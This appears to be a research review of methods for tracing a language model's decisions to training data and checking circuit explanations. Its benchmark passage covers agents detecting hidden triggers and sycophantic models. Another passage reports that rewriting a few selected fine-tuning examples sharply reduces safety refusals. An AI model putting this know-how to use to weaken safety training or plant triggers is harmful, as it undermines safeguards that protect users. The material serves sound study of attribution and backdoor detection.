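This takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model once, for each output to be explained. For a single output, that can be less compute than the alternatives need. In one image-classification test, TRAK and EK-FAC were both 20 to 100 times slower, although the compute they need hardly grows as the number of outputs increases. A logit difference counts as one output, because the calculation can start from the gradient of the difference.

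*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for many outputs by tracing weighted combinations of them back through training and estimating the result for each output from the combined results.

MAGIC needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight doesn't have a very different effect. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the texts used in those steps.

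### Scoring estimates against retrained models

The usual test of an estimate is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, each of the same size, and retrain the model without each one. They then compare the order of the measured outputs with the order of the predicted ones, using Spearman's rank correlation. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 is what guessing would give. Here is an invented example with four subsets:

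| Subset removed | Predicted change in logit difference | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.90 | −0.08 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| C | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| D | +0.10 | −0.01 |

Only B and C are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.8. But if the original logit difference was 0.35, the estimate predicts that removing A or B would change the answer, but removing either one doesn't. The LDS measures only the order of the effects, while explaining a decision depends on whether an effect is large enough to change the decision. The subsets are also random, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the few top-ranked texts are the right ones.

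With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, while the older methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's were sometimes off by more than a factor of ten. Scores fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, which is expected because the estimate is linear.

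The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because each test concerned one specific model with its random choices fixed, while TRAK and similar methods are meant to predict the average over random seeds.

### Errors that build up over training

Many trajectory methods use formulas for plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all language models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. They removed one example from one update, then ran the rest of training as before. They scored each version by the rank correlation between its estimates and the retraining results.

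| Model | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer improves every score, but Llama's score is still only 0.276 at the highest learning rate tested. In smaller image models, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after the removal. Estimates were nearly perfect for examples close to the end of training. They may therefore be poor when used to trace an answer to a page that the model saw early in a long pretraining run.

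In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how far back MAGIC can go when a model learns from scratch. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required the reverse order. They tested the models on 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

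Tracing the smaller model's whole run failed numerically. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far more than the common 32-bit format can hold. The calculation gave no finite score for 44.7% of the text blocks. Capping the gradient's size gave every block a score, but the LDS was 0.217 and 0.168 for two seeds, neither clearly better than chance.

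Short windows worked much better. In the larger model, Lee and colleagues traced 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, spanning the period before, during and after the model learned the skill. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, without following the updates, scored close to zero on the same tests. Longer windows can fail. A 400-step window in the smaller model scored −0.08, though the batches there were also smaller.

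A good score for one run is also weak evidence about another. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same text blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 across runs. The results were more consistent for kinds of text, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run.

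When the worked examples were actually removed, the model solved none of the 200 problems. It solved 126 when the arithmetic facts were removed, and 148 when random text was removed instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly for their format.

### Do the top-ranked texts matter?

An explanation usually lists the top-ranked texts, so the most relevant test is to remove those and retrain. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concept Influence* with Qwen2.5-7B and four fine-tuning datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Half of each dataset was harmless. Removing the examples ranked highest for "evil" behaviour substantially lowered the retrained model's "evil" score, and training on only the top-ranked examples raised it.

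This is good evidence that the rankings contain causal information, but not that the influence formula is needed to get it. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates an "evil" direction in the model, did about as well in many cases. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. Kowal and colleagues also warn that influence calculated for a single output tends to favour texts with similar wording. This is a particular problem when explaining one decision, because there is only one output to use.

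In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a finished model slightly towards the model's own output and another slightly away from it, then ranked the training texts by how much the two copies differed on them. They tested the rankings for four generated sentences by removing up to 100 highly ranked text segments, or 0.6% of the data, and retraining a small model from scratch. The retrained models predicted the sentences worse than models retrained without segments chosen by three other methods. This test comes closer than most to explaining single outputs, but it was small, with four sentences and a corpus of 2 million tokens.

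Other removal tests have gone badly. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to find the documents behind toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during training, chosen using a more precise version of the scores, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The document scores had apparently mixed toxic passages with common words and stray tokens in harmless text.

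Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in a more controlled setting. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents stated each fact. TRAK placed about 90% of the right documents at the top when each fact appeared in only one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

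Part of the cause is the way the usual loss treats confident predictions. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p / (1 − p))

Once a model has learned to give a fact a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is 1% of the log-odds gradient. The words that state the fact then add almost nothing to the document's score, and less predictable words dominate it. In one case, switching to log-odds moved the right document from 1,499th of 1,500 to 12th.

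Switching to log-odds also helped on the separate factual dataset from the previous section. Retraining without TRAK's top-ranked examples had lowered accuracy by 8%, but it lowered accuracy by 40% when TRAK used log-odds. For EK-FAC, combining log-odds with a score based only on each document's ten strongest tokens increased the drop from 30% to the 46% reported in that section. So some of the earlier failures came from details of the calculation rather than from the idea of influence.

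### Deleting an example or rewriting it

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which deleting or upweighting influential examples often had little advantage over doing the same to random ones (Zhe Li and colleagues, 2025; Dohun Lee and colleagues, 2026). Luo, Wang and colleagues asked whether the problem was the choice of examples or the decision to delete them.

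One study used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping their questions but rewriting the answers had strong effects in the expected direction.

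They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are safer. The model scored 0.841 when trained on the unmodified data.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to help refusal | Predicted to hurt refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
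| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

The first row is the closest to what the formula describes, but its two predictions were the reverse of what happened. The last row shows that the selected examples were still good places to intervene, since rewriting them did much more damage than rewriting random ones. The advantage was smaller on another safety test, where rewriting random examples lowered the score to 0.346 and rewriting the "helpful" ones lowered it to 0.334.

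Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can find training examples with a lot of leverage even if the scores don't predict the effect of reweighting those examples. This supports the claim that the model would have behaved differently if those examples had taught the opposite, but not that it behaved as it did because they were in the data.

### Different methods, different texts

Investigators using different methods often identify different training texts as influences on the same output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 models fine-tuned from seven base models on five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, or shared words.

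Methods from different families produced rankings with little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on embeddings.

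Even methods in the same family can rank the same data differently. Schoenegger and Roth found that simple gradient comparisons and influence functions with the inverse Hessian gave almost uncorrelated rankings of the full data, although either method's choice between two documents predicted the other's fairly well. They didn't retrain any models to find out which method was right. They point out that someone could use this disagreement to pick whichever method supports a claim they already favour.

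### What should an estimate predict?

Part of the disagreement is about what to estimate. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between removing a document, slightly changing its weight in training, and replacing the whole mixture of training data. They argue that an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why. Counting the 10 twice raises the mean by 1.2, removing it lowers the mean by 2, and replacing it with −10 lowers the mean by 5. The influence score for 10 gives estimates of a 1.5 rise for counting it twice and a 1.5 fall for removing it. It can't give the effect of the replacement, because that also depends on the gradient of the new number. Rewriting an answer, as Luo and colleagues did, is also a replacement.

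MAGIC treats retraining as the standard, with all random choices fixed so that an exact answer exists. Yu and colleagues are more doubtful about retraining as a target because its results vary with the seed, and they argue that agreement with it doesn't guarantee that a method finds the documents that state a fact. Both positions are reasonable, but the choice between them affects which methods look good. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may have almost no effect. A method that predicts this correctly would give all 50 a score near zero, and so do badly on a test of finding them.

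Retraining seems the better standard for explaining a decision, because the question is what the model would have done without certain training documents. Finding the documents that state a fact is a separate task, although it is a sensible way to choose a group to remove. The estimate then needs to be for the whole group, since the documents' individual scores may not add up to the group's effect.

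### When is an estimate good enough for one output?

An estimate can support an explanation of one output if earlier estimates made the same way matched the results of retraining for the same output and model, with removals of a similar size. They should have matched the size of the changes as well as their ranking. Suppose the logit for "her" is 0.35 higher than the logit for "his", and removing 200 particular passages is estimated to lower this difference by 0.6. If earlier estimates for this output were typically wrong by 0.05, it is reasonable to believe that the model would have written "his" without those passages. If they were typically wrong by 0.5, the estimate is only a reason to try retraining without them.

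When there is enough compute to retrain, an estimate is best used to choose which retraining experiment to run. One MAGIC calculation and one retraining run with the same seed together take about four to six times as much compute as the original training. The retraining then provides the evidence, so it doesn't matter much if the estimate was imprecise.

MAGIC can't be used on most published models because it needs the original batches in order and the optimizer's saved states, which few developers release. An outsider who has the final weights and the training data can still use EK-FAC or TRAK, but the texts they rank highest are best treated as candidate influences on the decision.

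An investigator who has intermediate checkpoints and the batches that followed them can study a short window of training. This can show which texts in those 100 steps moved the model towards "her", but any preference the model already had at the start of the window came from earlier data. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest wording conclusions about single passages differently from conclusions about whole kinds of text. A conclusion such as "This passage raised the score of 'her'" may not hold from one training run to the next, and a conclusion about a kind of text is more likely to.

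## What can be recovered when the training data are secret?

An outsider can often recover the general subject of a model's fine-tuning data, and sometimes a set of texts that would have had a similar effect. Neither shows which texts caused a particular decision. The best test is to train a similar model on the suspected data and see whether it makes the same decision. If it does, data of that kind could have caused the decision, but other data might also have caused it.

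### Who publishes their data?

Hardly any of the leading open-weight models come with their training data. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* ranks models by how much their developers disclose and how freely others can use it. The top 14 models in the index all come with their full training data. They include Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative and K2-V2 from the Institute of Foundation Models. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is 15th, and Nvidia has shared a substantial part of its training data.

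None of these 15 models is among the top 11 in Artificial Analysis' capability ranking, *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led that ranking in November 2026.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 27 open-weight releases and 14 that were more fully open. All 14 of the more open releases came with enough information to replicate the training data, but none of the open-weight ones did. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because data access helped determine which group a release belonged to. Developers stated the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but adequately described how they had acquired it for only five.

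Newer releases don't always disclose more. Meta's report on Llama 1 named its data sources and the proportion of each, while the Llama 3.1 report gave only broad categories. Training data can also be documented without all being released. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists every source used to train Soofi S and its share of the mixture, but one commercially licensed collection isn't redistributed.

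Without the training data, an outsider can't retrain a model with some of the original texts removed, rank those texts by influence or search them for a phrase. They can still calculate an influence score for any web page they have, but the score describes how the page would affect the model if it were in the training data.

### Searching open data for the output

For a fully open model, the obvious first step is to search its training text for its output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For the largest one, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per reply.

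1. For each starting point in the reply, find the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the training data.
2. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one. Runs also can't continue past the end of a sentence or start or end partway through a word.
3. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each run, and keep the runs with the lowest products.
4. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run, and rank them by how well their words match the prompt and the reply.

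The search is fast because an index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The longest match must be next to where the reply's text would fall in that order, much as the dictionary words that share the most first letters with a misspelled word are next to where it would appear.

The third step favours distinctive phrases over long ones. Three tokens with a frequency of 0.001 each give a product of 10⁻⁹, while five tokens with a frequency of 0.05 each give about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the shorter phrase ranks higher.

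Suppose a model writes "The princess lost her crown", and the training data contain "The princess lost her way" in one document and "He said she lost her crown" in another. The search would return "The princess lost her" and "lost her crown". The first document may have helped teach the model to write "her" here, but thousands of other documents may have helped too.

### Why a match is not a cause

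Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* shows that a model can complete a passage without training on an exact copy of it. Models retrained without exact copies still completed about 40% of the passages. When partial matches were also removed, they completed only about 1%, so most of the remaining completions had depended on similar text.

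The words that match training text may also have little to do with the decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to the moral judgements of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the judgement itself. This is probably partly because judgements are short, but a user who saw many highlighted phrases would still learn little about where the judgement came from.

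A missing match doesn't rule out the training data as the source of an output either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on code with changed variable and function names. In longer snippets, each changed name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A paraphrase or translation would presumably cause the same problem. The verbatim-completion researchers also fine-tuned models to reproduce six chosen passages using data that contained no long run of tokens from those passages.

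### Was a particular text in the data?

Membership inference tries to find out from the model alone whether a text was in its training data. Training on a text usually raises the probability the model gives it, but simple or common text gets a high probability anyway. Many methods therefore compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the text:

score = average log-probability per token (model) − average log-probability per token (reference)

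Methods without a reference are poor at detecting whether a text was in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compared texts from inside and outside the training data, matched for wording and, where possible, date and quality. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. The best methods averaged 0.68, and guessing gives 0.5. When the two groups of texts no longer matched, AUC shifted by up to 0.42. A method that seems to work may therefore have detected a text's date or style instead of its presence in the training data.

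In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining in the original order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with new documents. They had 7,814 matched pairs of documents and flipped a coin to choose which one from each pair to include. The original release was a nearly ideal reference because it was the same model trained without the new documents.

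For documents that were new to the model and appeared once, training raised the probability of a typical token by about 2.2% relative to the other document in the pair. The test had an AUC of 0.767 when it used the original release as the reference. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, it caught only 3.8% of the training documents. If 100 of 10,000 candidate documents were in the training data, the test would flag about four of them and 99 of the others, so only about 4% of the flagged documents would be training documents.

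Training on related texts can also raise a text's probability. The new training raised the probability of scientific papers that the researchers had never added, and this rise was larger than the added papers' extra gain over their partners.

Testing a whole collection is much easier than testing a single paper. Banaei and colleagues would have needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the collection was in the data, at the 5% significance level. They would have needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained using a different seed, and 87 with the checkpoint from before this stage of training. Repetition also makes detection easier, as the test caught most papers once they appeared between four and eight times.

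Someone studying a model with secret data can't train a close reference model, so the figure of 87 is probably more realistic for them, and even that may be optimistic. They also need comparable texts that they know were not in the data. Even then, they would learn only that the model was trained on the collection, which may not have affected the decision being explained.

### Working back from the weights

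If a developer has published both a base model and its fine-tuned version, the difference between their weights, Δθ, contains information about the fine-tuning data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) uses Δθ to approximate that data with texts from a public collection. One small training step on a text x moves the weights in the direction −∇L(x, θ). The paper's method, SELECT, looks for a set of texts whose combined steps point from the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

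SELECT adds texts one at a time, taking account of the ones it has already chosen, because picking the texts that individually match Δθ best doesn't work well. Suppose Δθ is (1, 1), and three texts would move the weights by (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8). The first two have the largest dot products with Δθ, but their sum, (1.9, 0), points 45 degrees away from it. The first and third add up to (1, 0.8), which is about 6 degrees away.

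In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 news articles to sort news into four topics. They searched a collection of Wikipedia passages that contained none of the articles, and used the fine-tuned model to label each passage. A new model trained on 1,000 passages chosen with SELECT classified 80% of test articles correctly. Accuracy was 66% with random passages, 48% with the passages that had the best individual matches, and 88% with the real data.

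SELECT recovered much of the training data's effect on the model, but not its content. On a measure of the distance in meaning between two sets of texts, the chosen texts were 1.07 from the real articles and the random texts were 1.11. In a separate check, replacing all the chosen texts with real ones reduced the distance to 0.685. SELECT did better when the collection it chose from included some of the real data, so it may help locate fine-tuning texts that are already public.

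Researchers can recover some real training examples from the model itself. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that open models readily reproduce examples from their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most were not exact copies, and the researchers estimate that comparing character strings would miss at least nine in ten of the reproduced examples. They could confirm the matches only because they chose models with public data. When the data are secret, nobody outside the company could tell a memorized example from an invented one.

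Other comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version reveal only the subject of the data. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most across many texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds signs of the subject in the differences between the two models' activations, even on the first five tokens of unrelated text. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained describe the subject in words.

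### Can language models infer how a model was made?

OpenWSP, the benchmark in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, covers this question more broadly. In 34 of its 152 tasks, an AI agent has to work out how someone made or altered a small language model, or what behaviour it hides. The other tasks mostly involve editing a model. The models have 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers shuffled their neurons and attention heads so that agents couldn't recognize the models. Agents can analyze the weights in Python and, in some tasks, run the model. For the first nine types of task below, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than answering without the weights, and 100 means perfect performance.

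| Type of task | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify two fine-tuning sources out of five | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Tell whether fine-tuning lasted 1, 3 or 10 passes | 31.8 | 10.4 |
| Estimate the proportions in a merge of models | 75.8 | 35.9 |
| Find layers copied from another model | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Identify a hidden edit from three options, and its layer | 83.8 | 64.6 |
| Describe a hidden edit without options | 62.3 | 25.0 |
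| Pick the sycophantic model of two | 49.2 | 66.5 |
| Pick the model with a hidden trigger | 97.0 | 64.0 |
| Name the trigger | 84.8 | 49.6 |
| Edit a specified behaviour (all tasks) | 65.2 | 51.4 |
| Teach a skill (all tasks) | 35.8 | 26.0 |

Each agent attempted each task once, and most rows cover ten or fewer attempts, so small differences mean little. Seven of the 11 agents scored 0 on identifying the fine-tuning sources.

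The scores for the fine-tuning sources are encouraging, but the agents chose from a list of five that was certain to include the right answers. An investigator studying a real model has no such list, and without one, language models tend to guess the most common kind of data. Even an investigator who knows the source still doesn't know which of its texts mattered for a given answer.

### Training a stand-in

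A surrogate experiment tests a suspicion about secret data. The investigator fine-tunes one copy of an available base model on the suspected kind of text and another on control text, then compares the two models' decisions on the same input. Unlike retraining on the true data, this experiment adds text that may never have been in the original data.

In an invented example, a company's model writes "her" after "The captain lost", while its published base model writes "his". An investigator suspects that the change came from training on novels about a woman who commands a ship, while a colleague suspects reports on women's football. The table shows the logit difference between "her" and "his".

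| Model | "The captain lost" | "The goalkeeper lost" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Company's model | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Surrogate trained on the novels | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Surrogate trained on football reports | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Surrogate trained on control text | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Training on either suspected dataset leads the model to use "her" for the captain, so the investigator's experiment would succeed even if the company had used only football reports. The goalkeeper sentence is evidence against the novels being the whole explanation. But it doesn't confirm that the company used football reports, since a general collection of stories about women might fit both sentences equally well.

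Morris and colleagues' results show the same problem in real models. Someone who suspected that their news classifier had learned from Wikipedia could have trained a surrogate on the selected passages and reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 88% for the original, which was trained on news. Both models must have been right on at least 68% of the test articles, so they made the same decision in most cases despite being trained on different texts. The Wikipedia passages carried information from the original model because it had labelled them, but none was in its training data.

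A surrogate that makes a different decision is also weak evidence against the suspected texts. They may have affected the company's model only in combination with other texts, or because the company trained for longer or at a higher learning rate. If the company hasn't published its base model, the surrogate has to start from a different one, which may change differently when trained on the same texts. Trying several amounts of data, training settings and seeds makes a negative result more convincing, but an outsider can't know whether any of them match what the company did.

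## How can a reconstructed explanation be checked?

An investigator can test whether the parts of the model named in an explanation are sufficient for the output, whether they are necessary, whether the output stays the same when everything else is removed in the most damaging way, and whether the explanation predicts decisions on new inputs. The strongest test is to apply the method that produced the explanation to a model with a known, planted mechanism. Each test can reveal false explanations that pass weaker tests. But several explanations of one decision can pass the same tests, and the investigator may then have no way to choose between them.

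### One decision, two reasons

Here is an invented network that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, left and right, which are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

left-only = max(0, left − right)

right-only = max(0, right − left)

count = left + right

overlap = max(0, left + right − 1)

It answers "yes" if left-only + right-only + count − 2 × overlap is above 0.5.

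| Left, right | Left-only + right-only | Count − 2 × overlap | Whole network | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and the connections between them. This network contains one circuit made of the neurons left-only and right-only, and another made of count and overlap. The two circuits share no neurons, and each alone gives the right answer to all four inputs.

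When left is 1 and right is 0, the network answers "yes". Left-only is sufficient for this decision because it gives a score of 1 by itself. Count is also sufficient, but it suggests a different reason. Left-only is active because left is 1 and right is 0, while count would also be active if both inputs were 1. Testing for necessity doesn't show which explanation is right, because the network still answers "yes" if either neuron is removed alone and changes to "no" only if both are removed.

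### False explanations that pass the first tests

A set of parts, like the six in the account of "her", can be sufficient for an output without working as the full model does. The result of a sufficiency test also depends on what the investigator keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the connections in a circuit with keeping every outgoing connection of its components. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when every outgoing connection was kept, which is the looser test.

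A part can be necessary just because the model needs it for nearly any answer, as with the closing bracket. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for new ones.

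Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they had on other capital questions, and the logit difference hardly changed. The neurons' activity was nearly the same for every question, so they probably carried no information about Paris or Stockholm. Comparing them with random neurons could not reveal this. Replacing activations with values from a similar input with a different answer is therefore a better test of an explanation of a single decision than setting them to zero.

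A still stricter test searches for the most damaging ablations. In the invented network, suppose an investigator keeps left-only and right-only, and the search removes overlap but leaves count. When both inputs are 1, the score is now 2 and the answer is wrongly "yes". The circuit made of count and overlap has no such weakness, so it does better on this test across the four possible input pairs. But for the single decision above, left-only and count both pass, because nothing else in the network can lower the score on that input. The search exposes explanations that leave out a necessary cancellation, but it can't show which of two parts is the better explanation when either is enough to produce the answer.

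### How many explanations fit?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations for a real but tiny network. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, the same task as the invented network. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR.

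The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that, when they intervened on them, behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

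Méloux and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind are not identifiable, in the statistical sense that the data and assumptions allow more than one explanation. They left open whether the problem extends to language models, and later studies disagree about how serious it is there.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John with the right name. The second came from a search that penalised reusing the first circuit's connections. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each scored 100% by itself. Removing either one and keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. So two almost entirely different circuits both pass the tests of sufficiency and necessity. Removing either one may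 lower accuracy because the 96 shared connections are essential, or because the rest of the model then favours the wrong name.

Bayat Makou and colleagues think that such differences are often superficial. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all for copying a token from earlier in the text. They deliberately varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. On this view, some connections are interchangeable and the search can easily return different ones each time, so two different circuits may describe the same mechanism.

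Mahale (2026) varied the method in *Explanation Multiplicity* and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale searched for the circuit behind the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit. Of the pairs of circuits found, 73% led to different statements. About 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late layers. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more than expected by chance, so Mahale rejects the idea that they were interchangeable.

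These two results don't necessarily conflict, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout and Mahale used many. More than half of Mahale's circuits also came from one of four scoring methods, and the study covers only one model and one task. But an investigator who reports a single circuit has made choices that someone else could reasonably make differently. Repeating the analysis with other reasonable settings would show which parts of the explanation depend on those choices.

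Yavuz found the same ambiguity in single decisions. In one example, a small model had to name the villain in the story of The Lion King's main character. The right answer is "Scar". Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a run on a simpler question, which asked only for the main character, Simba. This made the model answer "Simba". Across three models, this kind of replacement changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases.

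Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. Still, it makes sense that a close decision would have more alternative explanations, since many small changes could reverse it.

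Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. To say which weights produced an answer, though, a researcher needs to rule out alternative explanations or report them.

### Predicting decisions on new inputs

An explanation should predict what would change the decision. If count were the reason for the "yes" in the invented network, changing right to 1 would leave the answer at "yes", but the network answers "no". An explanation based on left-only predicts this "no", but it gives no reason to expect the "yes" that the network gives when only right is 1. The rule "exactly one input is 1" predicts all four answers. So does the false claim that the network computes its answer from count and overlap alone, which shows that an explanation can predict every decision and still be wrong about the mechanism.

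Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) built an automated system to test explanations of mistakes and other surprising behaviour in real conversations. In one conversation, a user showed Gemma-3-27B code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

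That result alone could mean that Gemma relied on the specific words "max" and "min" or, more generally, on names that suggest a range. The second explanation is better because "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. Several different edits were necessary to separate the two explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the rate of that behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. In some conditions, Claude could use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as lists of features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main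 target models, and the result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

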